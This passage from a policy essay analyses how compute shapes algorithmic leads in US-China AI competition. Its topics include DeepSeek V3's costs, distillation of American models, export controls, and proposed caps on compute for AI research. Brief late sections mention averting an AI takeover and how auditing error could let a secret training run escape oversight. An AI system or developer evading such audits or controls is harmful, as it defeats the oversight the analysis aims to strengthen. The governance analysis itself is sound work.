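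However, the best researchers tend to join the companies with the most chips. Wang writes that Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher pay, talented colleagues and access to much more compute. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. A company with more chips can therefore attract better researchers, an effect the two-rival model leaves out.

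Secrecy reduces δ, so it makes a lead larger and easier to keep. The effect is strongest when the field moves fast, because each month of delay is then worth more. But secrecy can hurt a company's own research if it keeps researchers from learning from one another's failed experiments. It also fails if somebody steals the secrets. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that operations less ambitious than stealing a finished model could also eliminate a substantial part of a developer's lead. Parrack calls the American lead in AI "functionally illusory" if China can copy models or algorithmic secrets overnight, and cites a 2024 RAND report to argue that the laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a state.

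A leader that slows down also gives its followers less to copy. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that American restraint would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. In the formula, a smaller gap reduces the spillover term, δ · G, and this slows a follower more if it depends heavily on spillover.

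Finally, the compute ratio won't stay constant. Rhodium Group projects that by 2030 the total compute installed in the United States could be 3 to 17 times what Chinese firms can use, depending on American controls and Chinese chip production. At r = 0.5 with AI researchers, the settled efficiency lead equals the compute ratio, so it would also be between 3 and 17 if each country acted as a single developer. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project expects the United States to lead if AI research takes off in the next few years, but accepts that China will be in a strong position if that happens only in the 2030s.

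## What happens to developers whose compute is restricted

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, so the progress of Chinese developers is a rough test of whether a compute lead turns into an algorithmic lead. If American laboratories use their extra chips to find better methods and keep them secret, Chinese models should fall further behind, but if methods spread quickly, the lag should stay about the same. The test is rough because the controls have never cut Chinese developers off completely.

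### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first US export rules by making the connections between chips less than half as fast as the H100's, but the US government banned its export to China too in October 2023. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3e24 FLOP.

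DeepSeek said this price excludes its earlier research and experiments. Two sets of experiments in Barnett's catalogue, on multi-head latent attention and multi-token prediction, together used about a tenth as much compute as V3's final run. DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025, by applying reinforcement learning to the finished V3 base model. The company says this added only $294,000 to the cost.

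DeepSeek clearly designed some of V3's methods to cope with the slow connections. In a mixture-of-experts model, chips constantly send tokens to experts on other machines. DeepSeek let each token visit at most four machines, reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, and scheduled the work so that data moved while the chips were calculating. A company with faster connections would have had less reason to do this. Some of V3's other methods would be useful to any developer. V3 does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster, and its latent attention saves memory.

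DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Liang estimated that the best Chinese methods needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Model design and training accounted for a factor of two, and data for another factor of two. The chip shortage may have pushed DeepSeek to look harder for savings, but in Liang's view Chinese methods were still behind American ones.

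### The lag in months

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. But they think two Chinese models from 2026, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3, released on 16 July, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see).

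Broader measures still show a lag. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had been four months behind the best closed ones since January, or 8 points on its capability index. Its October 2025 figures were three months and 7 points. In its comparison by country, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

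Later figures don't show a clear trend. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A Mozilla report again found a four-month lag, according to the Tom's Hardware headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newest model matched an earlier American model within 93 days. But the model trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a different index. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months.

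A difference of one month may mean little, because companies release models every few weeks or months and a Chinese model usually scores between two American ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01, explains that measuring the lag from the weaker American model makes it look too long, while measuring from the stronger one makes it look too short. To avoid this, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' scores.

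The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If American models now improve 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a four-month lag covers as much progress as seven and a half months used to. These comparisons also leave out unreleased models, some of which appear in Anthropic's published loss curve.

The lag gives a rough idea of the difference in algorithms. Suppose training compute at the frontier grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, so the leader has about 2.3 times as much as a developer four months behind. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one (the national ratio is about nine). If the Chinese laboratory is four months behind, the American laboratory's algorithms would be about 0.65 times as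 efficient (2.3 divided by 3.5), and the Chinese laboratory would get more out of each FLOP.

| Lag | American algorithmic lead if methods improve threefold a year | If methods improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 7 months | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 9 months | 1.8 | 4.5 |

At four months the American laboratories have no algorithmic lead in their public models. At seven months they have one, but it is smaller than the fourfold lead Liang saw in 2024. The calculation assumes that compute for final training runs differs by as much as total compute does. If American companies spend a smaller share of their compute on final runs, their algorithmic lead is larger than the table shows. Still, these numbers offer little evidence of an algorithmic lead that has been growing for years.

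### Inventing, copying and renting

Chinese developers may have kept up by finding good methods themselves, by learning from others, or by getting more advanced chips than the controls were meant to allow. Some evidence supports each explanation.

DeepSeek invented latent attention, and Chinese companies continue to work on efficiency. Z.ai says its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 matches models with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The comparison is Z.ai's own, and it concerns model size, not training compute. DeepSeek's published methods can't do much to close the gap with American companies, because those companies read the same papers.

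Published methods help Chinese companies catch up with one another. Moonshot closely based the design of its 2025 model, Kimi K2, on DeepSeek's V3, whose weights and technical report are public. Staff moves probably explain less, at least at DeepSeek. Liang said nobody who worked on V2, the model that introduced latent attention, had come back from overseas. Theft would leave few public traces, so outsiders can't tell how much it has contributed.

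Many documents describe distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), carried by AsiaOne. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

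The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere. Chinese models come close to the frontier but, on Epoch AI's index, have not led it since 2023. That record is consistent with the warning, but a shortage of chips would produce the same result.

Insiders disagree about how important distillation is. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since one wants to justify restrictions and the other wants credit for the models.

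In the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable and of using banned GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Fable 5 came out in June, less than seven weeks before K3. Unless Moonshot had access earlier, it could have used Fable's answers only in the last stages of training, after most of the pretraining was done. Those stages matter a great deal for coding, but distilling Fable would not explain how Moonshot trained such a strong base model.

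It is also unclear how many chips Moonshot had. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes the company's computing resources as comparatively limited. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) cites documents, reported by Bloomberg, that show it renting 32 servers inside China with Nvidia's banned B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, 32 servers would hold 256 chips, which could do roughly 1.2e24 FLOP in three months at a quarter of their peak speed. That is about a third of the compute used in V3's final run, enough for many experiments but far too little for a frontier model.

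Renting chips abroad could supply much more, and until November 2026 it was often legal. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after K3 appeared, a US agency began working out how Chinese companies were renting them. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reports that Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies in early November.

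Moonshot also had a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. A B300, a Blackwell chip, rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October, according to The Business Times. At that price the deal would have paid for 19 million chip-hours, or about 4e25 FLOP at a quarter of peak speed, more than ten times V3's final run. A comparison that counts only the chips inside China would miss all of this and make Moonshot's algorithms look much better than they are.

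### The rule of November 2026

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for Chinese companies' remote access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Moonshot dropped the Indonesian deal in the week Washington announced the rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Data centres in Asia began to sound out American customers to replace Chinese ones.

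People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing.

If that expectation is right, overseas chips matter a lot to Moonshot. Suppose each release requires a fixed amount of progress. If the time this takes is inversely proportional to compute, a doubled interval between releases implies that Moonshot would lose half its chips. Under the square-root law, it would have to lose three quarters. But the interval is only a loose measure of progress, because Moonshot could release smaller models on the old schedule, or wait longer and release a better one. Moonshot would also like the rule relaxed, which gives it a reason to stress the harm.

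Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November, but one of the sources said that better American safeguards against distillation, among other things, had held it up. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule can't explain the first delay, so that delay is some early evidence that Z.ai depended on American models' answers.

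Future delays will be harder to interpret because the safeguards and the chip rule now both restrict the same companies. Comparing companies may help separate the two effects. If developers that rented many foreign chips slow down while those with mostly domestic chips do not, hardware is the more likely cause. If developers with plenty of chips slow down too, losing access to American models is a better explanation. If a company keeps its pace without plenty of chips or access to American models, that would be strong evidence for home-grown methods.

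### What a voluntary cap would do

The Chinese record is a poor guide to what would happen if the leading developers limited their own compute. DeepSeek and Moonshot could learn from companies that had spent more. If all the leading developers accepted a limit, nobody would run the larger experiments for others to copy, so progress would probably slow more than the Chinese record suggests.

Dean and Larsen proposed such a limit in November 2026. AI companies would publish a summary of their workload logs every two weeks or so and let an outside auditor check it. They would then cap the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. The cap would cover running experiments, generating data, training more capable models and running AI systems that help with any of these. Companies could use the remaining chips to serve customers or do safety research.

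Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, though they call the estimate rough. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the time to adopt a more durable policy.

The hypothetical company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research, so capping that share at 15% reduces the compute for this research 4.3-fold. According to ronbodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026), the AI Futures Project's median forecast is that AI will surpass the top human experts in July 2027, six months after the cap would begin. If the cap makes research three times slower, those six months of progress would take 18 months, a delay of one year.

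How much slower research gets depends on who does it. The table again assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally.

| Who does the research | Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research slows by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2.1 times | 6 months |
| People | 0.5 | 2.6 times | 10 months |
| People and AI, each supplying half the labour input | 1 | 3.0 times | 12 months |
| AI | any | 4.3 times | 20 months |

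The compute cap slows research most when AI does the work, because less compute then means fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments. A one-year delay fits a company where people and AI share the work. Within the range shown here, the elasticity of substitution matters less than the share of labour that comes from AI.

The table probably overstates the delays, because total compute keeps growing. The model that ronbodkin describes assumes growth of about 180% a year. At that rate, 15% of a company's chips would do as much research after 17 months as 64% did at the start. A cap on the percentage therefore delays an acceleration but doesn't stop it, unless the cap gets tighter every year.

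An alternative is to make companies wait before they use a new model in their own research. Dario Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested these waits in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, where a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland and colleagues suggested a longer wait, perhaps nine months.

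elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research at once, while a waiting period has more of its effect later.

### Frontier models below 1e26 FLOP

Limits on compute get harder to enforce as strong models need less of it. Kaplan's figure of under 1e26 FLOP for most 2026 Claude models worried the commenter backslashN for this reason. The concern was about Plan A, a proposed international agreement under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. Publishing them is supposed to be safe because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. If a much smaller cluster is enough, a secret project could use them too. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A couldn't last as long as its designers think.

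About 13,000 H800s working at a quarter of their peak speed can do 1e26 FLOP in a year. If methods improve threefold over the next year, about 4,200 chips can then achieve the same result. Dean and Larsen argue that strong auditing could keep the error in a company's figures to about 6%, even if the company tries to cheat. But 13,000 chips would have been less than 1% of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025, so an audit with that error could miss a training run of 1e26 FLOP.

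Nesov replied to backslashN that the danger depends on which models are dangerous. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3e26 FLOP and that newer methods are three times as efficient. If both are right, matching it would still take 1e26 FLOP, and matching its successors would take more.

The objection is also weaker against Dean and Larsen's cap than against a limit on single training runs, because their cap covers a company's whole research programme. A company could hide one run in a small share of its chips, but not the research that makes the next model much better. A secret project under Plan A wouldn't need to do that research, because it could read about the new methods as soon as other developers published them.
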